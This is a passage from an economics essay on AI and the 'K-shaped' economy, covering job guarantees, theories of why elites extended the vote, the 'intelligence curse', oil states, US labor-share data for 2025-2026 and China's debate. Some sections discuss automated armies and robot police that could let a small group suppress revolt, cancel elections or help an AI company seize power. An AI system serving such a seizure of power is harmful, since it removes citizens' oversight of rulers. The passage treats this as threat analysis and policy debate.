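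It is less clear that displaced workers would fill these jobs. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, roughly 20 million Americans would be unemployed, matching the number of jobs in Sperling's illustration, but most of the unemployed would be office workers and professionals. Sperling rejects the idea that every coder can or wants to become a care worker. He cites research by David Autor and coauthors on towns that lost factories to Chinese competition. Employment there eventually recovered through health, education and other services, but the new jobs went more to people entering the labor market than to the former factory workers.

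Care work also fits badly with a job guarantee. The program must hire everyone, but parents of a severely disabled child want a carer who is patient, skilled and likely to stay. Choosing carers carefully would protect the child but leave some applicants without a job. A full guarantee would have to provide other work for them, which is more likely to be what critics call make-work. And if people came to accept machines as carers, even the best of these jobs could end up like the permit clerks'.

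Sperling also sees a problem in the fact that looking after a neighbor's disabled child counts as a job, while looking after one's own does not. He would consider paying some family carers if they met clear standards and the program had strong protection against fraud. The more kinds of contribution the state pays for, the closer his compact comes to the "participation income" that the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed in 1996, a payment for everyone who works, studies, cares for others or volunteers. But officials would have to check how people spent their time, and Sperling opposes today's work requirements partly because their paperwork keeps people from getting help they need.

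## The case that the real loss is political power

A government can cancel a job guarantee or a basic income as easily as it created one. Several writers on AI therefore worry less about jobs and pay than about ordinary people's leverage, their ability to pressure the powerful by striking, rebelling or refusing to fight. They think governments provide much of what they do because people have this leverage, and that automation could destroy it.

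### Why elites extended the vote

In the 19th century, the rich men who ran most European countries gave the vote to poorer people, who then taxed them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the rich did this to prevent revolution. They could have offered money instead, but the threat of revolution might pass within a year, and the payments would then stop. The vote is much harder to take back, so granting it was a credible promise of future payments.

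Suppose 80 percent of people are poor and earn $20,000 a year, and the average income is $50,000. Taxes can't exceed 40 percent because, above that rate, people would switch to untaxed work at home. In a democracy the poor majority taxes everyone at 40 percent and shares out the revenue equally, which leaves each poor person with $32,000. A revolution would let the poor take over the whole economy but destroy 60 percent of it, leaving each of them with $25,000. The poor would therefore prefer revolution to living on $20,000, but democracy leaves them better off than either.

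The elite could try to keep power by paying the same transfers only in years when a revolution is possible. If q is the chance of such a year and β is how much people value next year's income relative to this year's, accepting that deal is worth as much to a poor person as a steady income (in thousands of dollars) of

32 − 12β(1 − q)

With β at 0.9 and a chance to rebel one year in 25, the deal is worth $21,600. The poor would rebel, so the elite has to grant the vote. If the chance comes every other year, the deal is worth $26,600, and the payments are enough to prevent a revolt. So people who can threaten revolution all the time may get money instead of the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state in the 19th century but became a democracy only in 1919.

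This part of the theory is shakier than the rest. If the poor have a chance to rebel only one year in ten, occasional payments are worth just $22,300 a year to them, which is too little. But if they expect to get the vote at the next crisis, taking a payment now and waiting is worth $26,900, so they wait, and the elite can delay granting the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson's 2018 correction to *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?* revised the proposition about rare and frequent threats, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on the revision.

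The history is also disputed. Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey, the British prime minister, who said in 1831 that he was reforming Parliament to prevent the need for revolution. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misread him. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* supports the theory, but acknowledges that large demonstrations often failed to produce any obvious reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also mattered, especially when women got the vote. Fear of revolution was probably an important cause of democracy in some countries, which is enough reason to worry about that fear disappearing.

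### What automation would change

In the model, the elite pays nothing in years when a revolution can't succeed. Automation could make every year like that.

Strikes would probably lose their force first. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* recounts how American dockworkers recently won protection against fully automated equipment, and how Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI after a strike of nearly five months. Both groups could stop production. If a port earns $1 million a day and can't run without its workers, a strike costs the owners $1 million a day. If machines can keep 95 percent of the port running, a strike costs them $50,000 a day, and they can wait for the strikers to run out of savings. The dockworkers may find it hard to renew their protection once ports can run without them.

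Automation's effect on violence could matter even more. A ruler who wants to crush a protest needs thousands of soldiers and police officers, and some of them may refuse to shoot their neighbors. Robots and drones would not refuse unless somebody had designed them to. Weapons have changed the balance of power between rulers and ruled before. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes how scarce bronze weapons let a small elite of chariot warriors dominate the battlefield, until cheaper iron made it possible to arm a large part of the population. Power then spread more widely and inequality fell.

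Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance whose argument Trammell and Patel discuss, expects automation to undo many of the changes that helped democracy spread. Landowners had good reason to fear poor voters, who could divide up an estate. Factories are harder to divide, and their owners benefited from public schools because they needed educated workers. Crowded cities and mass armies also made ordinary people more dangerous to ignore. With full automation, owners would no longer need educated workers, and machines could put down a revolt. People living on welfare payments would also have more reason to demand radical redistribution, so owners would have more to fear from elections.

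Garfinkel adds that democracy was very rare for about five thousand years and has been common for only about two hundred. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all the states in it were poor farming societies, but it does show that people can live under dictatorships for a very long time. von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, similarly argues that modern democracy arose from an unusual set of conditions that may not last.

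### Stable oligarchy

People who expect inequality to cause upheaval are right about the motive. In the earlier example, suppose automation raises the average income tenfold, to $500,000, while the poor still earn $20,000. Revolution would then be worthwhile for the poor even if only 4 percent of the economy survived it, whereas before automation about a third had to survive.

But the rich would also pay far more to avoid democracy, because it would now cost each of them $768,000 a year, up from $48,000. *Democratization or Repression?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 1999) finds that elites are more likely to choose repression when inequality is high, for this reason. In its model, an elite that can put down any revolt at no cost makes no concessions. The poor know that they would lose and be punished, so they don't rebel.

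If that happened, extreme inequality would be politically stable, contrary to the premise that people who lose both income and standing will cause upheaval. They might be furious and still do nothing, because nothing they could do would help.

Losing political power would be worse for most people than unrest. Revolts kill people and destroy property, but the fear of them has made governments share wealth. South Korea redistributed half its farmland in a 1949 reform, and Taiwan nearly a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute both reforms to rulers' fear of communist revolution. Rulers who don't fear revolt can leave a bad policy in place for generations.

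The poor would not necessarily starve. Paying every American $50,000 a year would cost about $17 trillion, which is more than half of the country's current output but less than 3 percent of an economy twenty times as large. A few owners could support everyone out of kindness or guilt. But the recipients would have no way to object if the owners' heirs reduced the payments or attached humiliating conditions.

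The path to this kind of stability could still be violent. Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* argues that revolution is most tempting when people have little to lose, for instance during a recession. Mass layoffs might therefore cause serious unrest while employers still needed many workers and armies still consisted of people. Nobody would know how reliable the first robot police were until somebody tested them, and this uncertainty about who would win could make the period worse. In Acemoglu and Robinson's 1999 model, the poor don't know how strong the elite is, so a small concession can look like weakness and encourage them to rebel. The elite may therefore prefer either to crush the opposition or to give in completely.

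Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 model is a good account of how people without power might gain it, but it is less helpful for today's rich democracies, where people already have the vote and the question is how they might lose it. They assumed that an elite can't take the vote away again, because people are hard to exclude once they have formed political parties. Automated repression would make excluding them easier.

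### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine think rulers could lose interest in ordinary people even without a coup. They think states and companies look after people because people earn money for them and can threaten their hold on power. Governments build schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. By Dorrell's figures, taxes on employment provided about 67 percent of government revenue in the United States in 2024, and 46 percent in Britain.

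Drago and Laine expect that to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the work people do. Governments would then get most of their revenue from companies that make or use AI. Corporate taxes provided only 11.5 percent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022. As that share grew, spending on people would bring the government less and less in return. A country that taxed its AI companies to support its citizens might also fall behind a rival that spent the money on more AI. Drago and Laine call the resulting loss of interest in people the intelligence curse.

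They also argue that although parents may well prefer human teachers, this wouldn't guarantee plenty of teaching jobs, because somebody has to pay the teachers and the state would no longer gain anything by doing so. The same goes for any human service that people can afford only because they have wages or public support.

Laine had made part of this case in an earlier essay on why capital will matter more than ever after AGI, which became a chapter of *The Intelligence Curse*. Today even a very rich person may struggle to find and keep the most talented people, which gives talented people without money a way to rise. They would lose it if money could buy any amount of excellent AI labor. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Laine imagines that even in the best case, society would resemble a much richer but more static and unequal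 Norway.

Retired people are a counterexample to the claim that states neglect anyone who doesn't earn money for them. They can't go on strike and are unlikely to revolt, yet democracies spend enormous sums on their pensions and health care. This is partly because retired people vote, and partly because younger people have retired parents and hope to retire themselves, a kind of sympathy that doesn't depend on anyone's usefulness. Drago and Laine don't deny that culture and institutions matter, but they argue that economic incentives tend to outweigh them in the long run, which is much harder to test.

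### What oil states suggest

Drago and Laine base their argument on "rentier" states, which get their income from natural resources instead of from taxing their citizens' work. These countries tend to have slower growth, more poverty and worse government than countries with more varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse.

Not all of their examples are convincing. They point to the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has minerals worth more than $24 trillion and where nearly three quarters of the people live on less than $2.15 a day. But those minerals earn nobody any rent while they are still in the ground, and a long history of war seems at least as good an explanation for the poverty. Comparisons between countries can also get cause and effect backwards. Suppose two countries each sell $10 billion of oil, but one produces $90 billion of other things and the other only $10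 billion. Oil is 10 percent of output in the first country and 50 percent in the second, but the second may depend more on oil because bad government had already kept the rest of its economy small.

Scholars also disagree about how oil money affects the way rulers treat their people. Some expect rulers to buy loyalty with generous benefits, others expect them to keep the money, and both happen. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea from Eibl and Hertog's *From Rents to Welfare* (2024). Each country received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle took the money.

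Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threats that rulers faced. Oman's rulers dealt with a subversive movement in the 1960s and 1970s and used welfare to win people over. Eibl and Hertog also compare oil-rich and oil-poor countries statistically to test whether the pattern holds worldwide. Their explanation fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory well, and it weakens the hope that the owners of AI will be as generous as the Gulf monarchs. If those monarchs were generous because they were afraid, rulers with automated armies might have less to fear and behave more like the president of Equatorial Guinea.

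Rulers' fear of revolt may not protect benefits for long either. Rice University's *Mideast energy subsidy reforms succeed against the odds* (2019) describes research by Jim Krane, who found that Gulf governments had cut energy subsidies and raised taxes, although the standard theory said they needed subsidies and low taxes to keep citizens loyal. This counts against the theory, because the bargain between rulers and citizens was less rigid than scholars had thought. But it supports Drago and Laine's objection that the threat of revolt is unreliable because rulers can take back whatever they concede.

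Small payments may not even keep the peace. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, conclude that sharing a large part of a country's oil wealth can prevent violence, while sharing a small part can trigger it. They also find that paying people directly prevents conflict better than giving the money to local governments. An owner class that still had reason to fear revolt would therefore be unwise to offer a token dividend.

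Norway is the hopeful case. When it discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a free press. It put much of the oil money into a public fund. Drago and Laine cite research that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norwegians get their share of the oil money as voters, so it doesn't depend on whether their rulers feel threatened.

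But Norway gets only about 30 percent of its government revenue from oil, compared with 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Most of the rest depends on an ordinary economy that Norwegians could halt by refusing to work. So Norway shows that a strong democracy can handle a great deal of unearned wealth, but not that democracy would survive if nobody's work were needed. The Gulf monarchies aren't a test of that either, because their rulers still rely on human soldiers.

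### Can people keep power without working?

Trammell and Patel agree that robot armies could make revolutions much easier to suppress, but they think people who aren't needed for production can still have power, because being able to cause serious damage may be enough. They imagine a disgruntled worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him $100,000 a year. This would be illegal, but they argue that the law is a political choice, and that a society could, with some imagination, give everyone enough disruptive power to demand a say, but not enough to bring down the world. They compare this to people going to the gym once work stopped keeping them fit.

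The virus seems to be a poor substitute for a strike. A strike needs thousands of people to agree, so it usually reflects a widely shared grievance, while the threat of a virus gives power to whichever individual is most reckless. If one American in a million made such a threat, there would be about 340 blackmailers, and the rest of the population would want them caught as much as the rich would. The government would also have a reason to watch everybody, and Boix, a political scientist at Princeton, expects AI to strengthen states' ability to monitor and repress people in any case. Trammell and Patel don't say what the political equivalent of a gym would be, beyond spreading the ownership of capital widely. But ownership gives people power only while courts and police protect their property, so it can't easily keep the courts and police honest.

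The other half of their reply is stronger. They expect automation to make redistribution easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages. In his answer to Laine, the blogger Scott Alexander similarly argues that voters who reject wealth taxes today might feel differently about immortal, unemployed plutocrats. He thinks it fairly likely that governments would step in. He also notes that if many companies and institutions had powerful AI, perhaps none could assemble a coalition strong enough to overthrow the government.

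This answers the claim that useless people must become powerless, because votes count whether or not the voters work. But it applies only "as long as democracy lasts", and whether democracy would last is the point in dispute. Elections work partly because soldiers, police officers and officials expect one another to obey the winner. Cancelling an election today requires the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse. If machines did those people's jobs, a much smaller group might be able to cancel one. Even without a coup, a government that got most of its money from a few AI companies could become more responsive to them than to voters, a danger Dorrell raises.

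Much therefore depends on whose orders the machines follow. Alexander suggests that governments check whether AI companies instruct their models to obey the company or the government when the two conflict, and ask for the latter while companies can still easily agree. That might prevent a company from seizing power, but it would also make it easier for a president to stay in office after losing an election, unless the machines were also instructed to refuse.

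## Whether incomes are diverging now, and whether AI is the cause

The arguments about lost wages and lost power both begin with income moving from workers to owners. By the usual measures, that is happening in the United States. In 2026 pay fell to its smallest recorded share of national income, while profits and stock prices rose sharply. The evidence that AI caused this shift by doing people's jobs is much weaker.

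### Who does the spending

The most widely repeated statistic about the K-shaped economy is an estimate by Moody's Analytics, a financial research firm, that the richest tenth of Americans by income do almost half of all consumer spending. Moody's put their share at 49.2 percent in mid-2025, then corrected for taxes and lowered its figure for that year to 45.8 percent, according to a Bloomberg article in Advisor Perspectives (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the top fifth account for 60 percent, up from 50 percent just before the internet bubble.

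Mark Zandi, the chief economist at Moody's, infers this spending from what people own rather than observing it directly. Every three years the Federal Reserve surveys households about their assets, and every quarter it publishes how much money flows into each kind of asset. Zandi uses these to estimate roughly how much each income group saves, and counts whatever it doesn't save or pay in taxes as spending. Any mistake about saving therefore leads to a mistake about spending. If the estimate of a group's saving is $10 too low, the estimate of its spending will be $10 too high.

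The economist Antoine Levy objects that the top tenth receives about half of all income before tax but only 30 to 37 percent after taxes and benefits. Rich people also save more of their income than others do, so their share of spending must be lower still.

In the main official survey, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the top tenth accounted for just 22.9 percent of spending in 2024, slightly less than in 2014. At that share, the average household in the top tenth spends 2.7 times as much as the average household below it, compared with 7.6 times at the Moody's figure. The official number is probably too low, because people forget some of what they buy and the richest are the least willing to answer questions about money. Two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas got a result close to Zandi's for the top fifth, but they used his method, so they would have repeated most of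 its errors.

Zandi says he is more confident about the upward trend than about the level. Beacon Economics, a consulting firm, thinks he is almost certainly wrong about both. Levy's argument seems to refute the 45.8 percent figure, but it has little bearing on the trend.

### The gap narrowed in 2026

Card payment records measure spending without requiring guesses about saving, though each bank's records cover only its own customers. Around the end of 2025, card spending by the top third of Bank of America's customers was growing by 2.6 percent a year and spending by the bottom third by 0.6 percent, according to Fox Business' *Widening K-shaped economy pattern across income groups*. The Bank of America Institute's *Consumer Checkpoint* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the bottom third's spending was growing by 5.4 percent and the middle third's by 4.9 percent. Only the top 5 percent were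 still widening their lead. According to Axios' *The closing of the U.S. economy's K-shaped gap* (2026), the gap was narrowing because poorer households were catching up, not because richer ones were cutting back.

Better pay seems to be part of the reason. Rogelberg cites Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta figures showing that in late 2025 wage growth for the lowest-paid quarter of Americans was the slowest in about a decade. In July 2026 after-tax wages in Bank of America's bottom third were 5.2 percent higher than a year earlier, and they were growing faster than those of high earners for the first time since December 2024. Tax refunds were also larger than usual.

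WTXL's *The spending gap between wealthy and lower-income Americans may be narrowing* (2026) reports that some economists suspect poorer households were just borrowing more. The bank's records offer only limited support for this. In every income group, more customers were paying off their whole credit card balance each month, although the share making only the minimum payment also rose slightly. Higher prices are another possible explanation, since someone who pays more for the same tank of gasoline spends more without being better off.

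Equal percentage growth also widens the gap in dollars. If one household spends $100,000 a year and another $40,000, and both spend 5 percent more, the gap grows from $60,000 to $63,000.

Zandi's own figures from the same summer look quite different. In EconoFact's podcast *The Economy and the Tenuously Resilient Consumer* (2026), he says consumption by the top fifth has grown by 4 percent while everyone else's has been flat. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) reported in November that affluent shoppers were again driving retail growth. It relied mostly on company results, such as an 8 percent rise in spending on American Express cards, and discount stores were also doing well.

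The card data are probably the best guide to short-term changes, since Zandi's quarterly figures are noisy. They suggest that a gap opened in 2025 and mostly closed within about a year, except at the very top. Refunds, fuel prices and pay can change that fast. If machines were permanently replacing low-paid workers, those workers' spending would probably not recover so quickly.

### What 49.6 percent means

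Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and profits reached a record share (International Business Times, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, 2026). The year could become the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

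The Anthropic Institute's model has a labor share of 60 percent without AI and 45.2 percent in its extreme scenario. Those numbers aren't directly comparable with the 49.6 percent figure because the measures include different things, so they don't show that the extreme scenario has nearly arrived.

| Measure | Labor's share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Employee compensation | 49.6% (third quarter) | Employees' pay and benefits as a share of all income, including depreciation and taxes |
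| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 53.0% (third quarter) | Nonfarm businesses only, with an estimate for the work of the self-employed |
| Anthropic Institute model | 60% (without AI) | Income divided between workers and owners |
| Net share | 68.3% (second quarter) | What remains after depreciation and taxes |

DiSalvo and York's breakdown for the Tax Foundation shows one way to get from a labor share of about 50 percent to one of 60 percent. If 60 percent of the 6.7 cents that went to sole proprietors and partners was pay for their work, labor received 54.4 cents of each dollar instead of 50.4. A model with only workers and owners leaves out the 9.8 cents that went to taxes. Labor's share of the remaining 90.2 cents is 60 percent.

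Small quarterly changes don't mean much either, because the figures can be revised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put its measure at 52.9 percent for the second quarter, according to GDN Online. The Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) then gave 53.0 percent for the third quarter and called it the lowest since the series began in 1947, so the Bureau must have raised the second-quarter figure.

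The long decline is much larger. Popular Information puts the same measure at 63.9 percent in early 2000. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the decline was already more than two decades old. Greg Ip of The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Axios (2026), makes the same point about rising profits. GDN Online blames the long decline on weaker unions, globalization and automation, with AI as a possible further cause. Hardy, in *The Economy Is Doing Great — for Everybody but Workers*, cites New York Fed research that found labor's share falling in all industries. If AI were the main cause, labor's share should have fallen mostly in industries that use a lot of AI.

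### Could it be an accounting change?

Some economists think labor's share of income hardly declined over the long run. Cole, in *A Walkthrough of Gross Domestic Income*, argued in 2015 that the shares of workers and owners had stayed constant once benefits, taxes and depreciation were counted. In his round numbers, workers received half of all income and owners a quarter, while business taxes and depreciation made up the rest. Without depreciation and those taxes, labor's share is 67 percent, almost the same as the 68.3 percent for 2026, but the rounding could easily hide a change of two or three points.

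Statisticians have also changed what they count as income. In the American national accounts, they once treated the software that companies bought as an everyday expense, like electricity. They have treated it as an investment since 1999, and have done the same with research since 2013. Suppose a company sells $100 of goods, pays $60 in wages and spends $10 on software. The change raises its measured income from $90 to $100, so the workers' share falls from 67 to 60 percent even though their wages are the same.

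Statisticians applied the new rule to earlier years too, but it lowers recent labor shares the most because companies now spend far more on software and research. In 2020 the economists Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng attributed the entire long-run decline in the labor share to the new rule.

AI may be having a similar effect now. The income used to replace obsolete chips counts as capital income in the gross figures. If companies owned $1 trillion of chips that lost 30 percent of their value each year, replacing them would take almost 1 percent of national income. Labor's gross share would fall, but owners wouldn't have any more to spend.

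This can't explain the recent rise in profits, because the official profit figures already subtract depreciation. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows annualized profits rising by $384 billion in the second quarter and another $206 billion in the third, together about 1.8 percent of national income.

Long offers a different defense in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (2026), written for a technology policy think tank. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries grew by 68 percent. Rental income, which includes what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes, grew by 92 percent, and taxes on production and imports by 87 percent. Part of the share of income that workers lost therefore went to homeowners and the government.

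That is true, but it accounts for less than it seems to, because these categories are small. If homeowners' imputed rent had grown only as fast as wages, it would be about half a cent lower per dollar of income today. The same calculation gives at most one cent for taxes and about 2.6 cents for after-tax corporate profits, which grew by 113 percent.

Long replies that most of the extra profit never reached shareholders, because dividends and interest grew by 52 percent while the profits that companies kept grew by 168 percent. But the profits they keep still belong to the shareholders. Companies can use them to expand, which makes the shares more valuable, or to buy back their own shares, which the national accounts don't count as dividends.

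The accounting objections are much stronger against the claim that workers have lost ground steadily since 2000 than against the claim that profits have recently taken an unusually large share.

Workers' pay has meanwhile risen a little. In the third quarter of 2026, average hourly compensation was 1.0 percent higher than a year earlier after inflation, and output per hour was 2.1 percent higher. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that real wages were falling, and real hourly compensation did fall in the second quarter, at an annual rate of 1.9 percent, before recovering in the third. The average also includes executives, so it may hide falling pay for some workers. Still, if incomes are diverging, it seems to be because workers' pay is rising slowly rather than falling.

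### Stocks and who owns them

The richest 1 percent of Americans get about a tenth of labor income but over half of capital income, according to Platypus Economics. If five percent of national income moved from labor to capital and those proportions stayed the same, their share of all income would rise by about two percentage points.

National income leaves out gains in the value of stocks, so none of the measures of labor's share include them. Rogelberg cites calculations by the economist Edward Wolff that the wealthiest fifth of American households own nearly 93 percent of all stock. The S&P 500 rose by about 20 percent in the year to July 2026, and those households would have received about 93 percent of the gain.

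AI has clearly contributed to these gains. Rogelberg also reports that companies connected to AI accounted for about three quarters of the S&P 500's returns between ChatGPT's release and November 2025. That share probably overstates AI's contribution, because the largest of these companies also earn money from advertising, online shopping and office software. But much of the increase surely reflects what investors expect companies to earn from AI.

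Rising stock prices also affect who spends. Among Bank of America's customers, spending by the top 5 percent grew faster than their wages in both June and July, which the bank attributes largely to the stock market. So AI probably explains some of the remaining gap in spending, and it could do so without replacing any workers. A stock market crash would narrow the gap, though it might put many people out of work.

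### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment is an August 2025 study of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They looked at workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Since late 2022, employment in this group had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed workers of the same age. Older workers in the exposed occupations had kept their jobs.

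Brynjolfsson and his coauthors compared workers within the same companies, which cancels out cuts that fall on all kinds of staff, such as those a company might make when sales are weak. The comparison can't rule out causes that affect some jobs more than others. For example, interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and a company that postpones new projects as a result may need fewer junior programmers but just as many receptionists.

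The Budget Lab at Yale University looked at the whole workforce in October 2025 and found little sign of disruption. Its researchers reasoned that if AI were transforming work, people would be moving between occupations unusually fast. The mix of occupations had changed only slightly faster than it did when the internet spread, and the change began before ChatGPT came out.

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reached a similar conclusion from more recent data. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes his analysis. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. Unemployment had not worsened more among people whose jobs contain many tasks that customers use Claude to automate than among people in less exposed jobs. McCrory thinks this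 is because AI's abilities are so uneven that no occupation consists entirely of tasks Claude handles.

But McCrory also found that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had slowed over the past year. These findings are compatible because the affected group is small. If 2 percent of all workers are in their early twenties and in highly exposed jobs, a 13 percent fall in their employment lowers total employment by about a quarter of one percent, even if none of those left without these jobs finds other work.

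Unemployment figures by occupation can also miss new graduates, who have the most reason to worry. American statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. Payroll records are therefore a better place to look for this kind of harm.

Economy-wide figures show no sign of large-scale replacement of workers through September 2026. Total hours worked in nonfarm businesses were 0.2 percent higher than a year earlier, while output was 2.3 percent higher. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) shows the same gap between strong output and weak employment. Output per hour has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, the same as its average since 1947, so this gap need not mean that machines are doing people's work. Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026) reports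 that Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains so far predate AI.

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, McCrory's boss, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The evidence so far does not refute him, since that period runs until 2030 and the models keep improving. If he were right, we would expect to see a weak job market for beginners first, as we do now, but a hiring slowdown unrelated to AI would look much the same.

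### Inflation, tariffs, interest rates and housing

Several other things can produce a K, and some of them lower labor's share directly.

Inflation can lower labor's share, which falls whenever companies raise their prices faster than their labor cost per unit of output. That cost rose by 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter, so any faster rise in prices would have reduced labor's share. When oil becomes more expensive, for example, oil companies earn more from each barrel while their workers' pay stays about the same. The higher price also hurts poorer households more, because they spend more of their income on fuel.

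National income includes tariff revenue, which counts as a tax on imports and goes to neither workers nor owners. Tariffs can therefore lower labor's share of that income without making shareholders richer.

High interest rates help people with savings, hurt people with debts and discourage hiring. AI may be partly causing the high rates, if Krugman is right about the data center boom.

Housing divides people by whether they already own a home. Rental income has grown faster than wages since 2015, and Long blames this on how few homes Americans have built. Rent alone can put a tenant with a steady job on the lower arm.

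Nobody seems to have worked out how much of the recent fall in labor's share each of these factors explains. But they were all contributing in 2025 and 2026, so the fall's coinciding with the AI boom is poor evidence that AI caused it.

### China's K

China is also having an AI boom, and writers there have been debating K-shaped divergence. In *热AI，冷消费* ("Hot AI, Cold Consumption", 2026), Liu Chenjie describes an economy where AI, semiconductors and advanced equipment are thriving while property, traditional manufacturing and services for domestic customers struggle. Technology companies' profits have done little for wages or household spending.

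This is mainly a split between industries. Much of the damage to the lower arm came from the property collapse, which AI didn't cause. Owners aren't all doing well either. By Liu's figures, capital in the real economy earns 32 trillion yuan a year on a stock of 675 trillion, a return of less than 5 percent, and the return has been falling.

Liu describes two ways the gap could close. In "local" convergence, the booming industries slow down or the old ones recover for a while, but nothing connects them. In "diffusive" convergence, AI makes the old industries more productive, and the gains reach households through wages and social insurance. He wants subsidies for AI that assists workers, help for small companies that can't afford it, and some redistribution of the returns to AI capital. The new sectors produced only about 18 percent of China's output in 2025, so he thinks the country can't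 let the old ones fail.

Liu expects AI to make the split worse if governments do nothing. He relies heavily on the Anthropic Institute's scenarios for the United States as evidence, so his warning about Chinese workers is also mostly a forecast.

Hu Yanping, a professor at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, argues in *智能经济并不必然走向K型经济* (2026) that an AI economy need not become K-shaped. He distinguishes four kinds of K, which usually overlap:

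- the ordinary inequality of any market, in which a few do far better than most;
- a spiral in which wealth and power attract more of both;
- new industries replacing old ones;
- industries and consumers diverging at the bottom of a business cycle.

He thinks only some of these are dangerous. The argument about owners and workers concerns the spiral, while Liu's description of China mostly concerns the last two.

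The United States and China both have booming AI industries, but American consumption grew at an annual rate of 6.6 percent in August 2026, according to Econbrowser, while Chinese consumption stayed weak. An AI boom evidently doesn't determine how households fare, which also depends heavily on what else is happening to their wages and to the value of what they own.

### What is measured and what is forecast

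The low share of income going to pay, the high share going to profit and the concentration of stock ownership have all been measured, although revisions and different definitions can shift the first two by a few points. The gap in spending is measured much less reliably. Few people dispute that AI has raised stock prices, but those prices partly reflect profits that investors expect AI companies to earn in the future. If those profits never come, part of the gains at the top will disappear.

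The claim that AI is moving income from workers to owners by taking over workers' tasks is still almost entirely a forecast. The Anthropic Institute's substantial and extreme scenarios combine a falling labor share with unusually fast productivity growth, but so far only the fall in labor's share has appeared. "So-so" automation could lower labor's share without raising productivity much, but it would also have to displace many people, and no one has found such displacement except among young workers in exposed jobs.

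## What happens to people who lose work but keep an income

If machines displace people on a large scale, a rich government could replace much of their pay. That might not be enough if people also get their social standing from work. This idea is hard to test, because people who lose a job usually lose income too, and people who are already ill or depressed are more likely to be out of work.

A handful of studies separate the effects of losing work from the effects of losing pay, at least partly. They leave little doubt that losing a job does harm beyond the lost money, but their explanations differ. If jobs supply something that people need and can't easily get elsewhere, governments have a good reason to protect jobs. If unemployed people suffer mainly because everyone expects them to have a job, a society could instead make respect depend less on having one.

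### Marienthal and Jahoda's list

Marienthal was an Austrian factory town with one large employer, which shut down during the Great Depression. The social scientists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the residents and published their findings in 1933. Residents had more time to read but borrowed fewer library books. Jahoda and her colleagues classified them as unbroken, resigned, desperate or apathetic. One woman said that going back to the factory would be the happiest day of her life, and not only because of the money.

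But the families had also become poor, and the researchers had no comparison group, as Kasy and Lehner (2025) note in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*. Nobody can tell from Marienthal alone how much of the despair came from idleness rather than poverty.

Jahoda kept working on the question, and by 1982 she had a list of five things that jobs supply besides money:

- **Time structure:** a worker has to be somewhere at a set hour.
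- **Social contact:** she meets people outside her family.
- **Collective purpose:** she contributes to something that nobody could do alone.
- **Status:** she has a recognized place in society.
- **Activity:** she has to keep busy, even on days when she would rather not.

None of these requires a wage. A school gives its pupils all five, and so does a volunteer fire brigade, so the list doesn't show that people need jobs in particular. But the people of Marienthal could have organized something similar, and most evidently didn't.

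In 1938, Lazarsfeld and a coauthor reviewed more than 100 Depression-era studies of unemployment. According to Kasy and Lehner, these studies generally found that unemployment made people apathetic rather than politically radical.

### Paid work against equal cash

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) provides the cleanest test. It compared people who earned money with people who simply received it in refugee camps in Bangladesh. The 745 participants were Rohingya who had fled Myanmar and could not legally take formal jobs in Bangladesh. At the start, 78 percent of them screened positive for depression.

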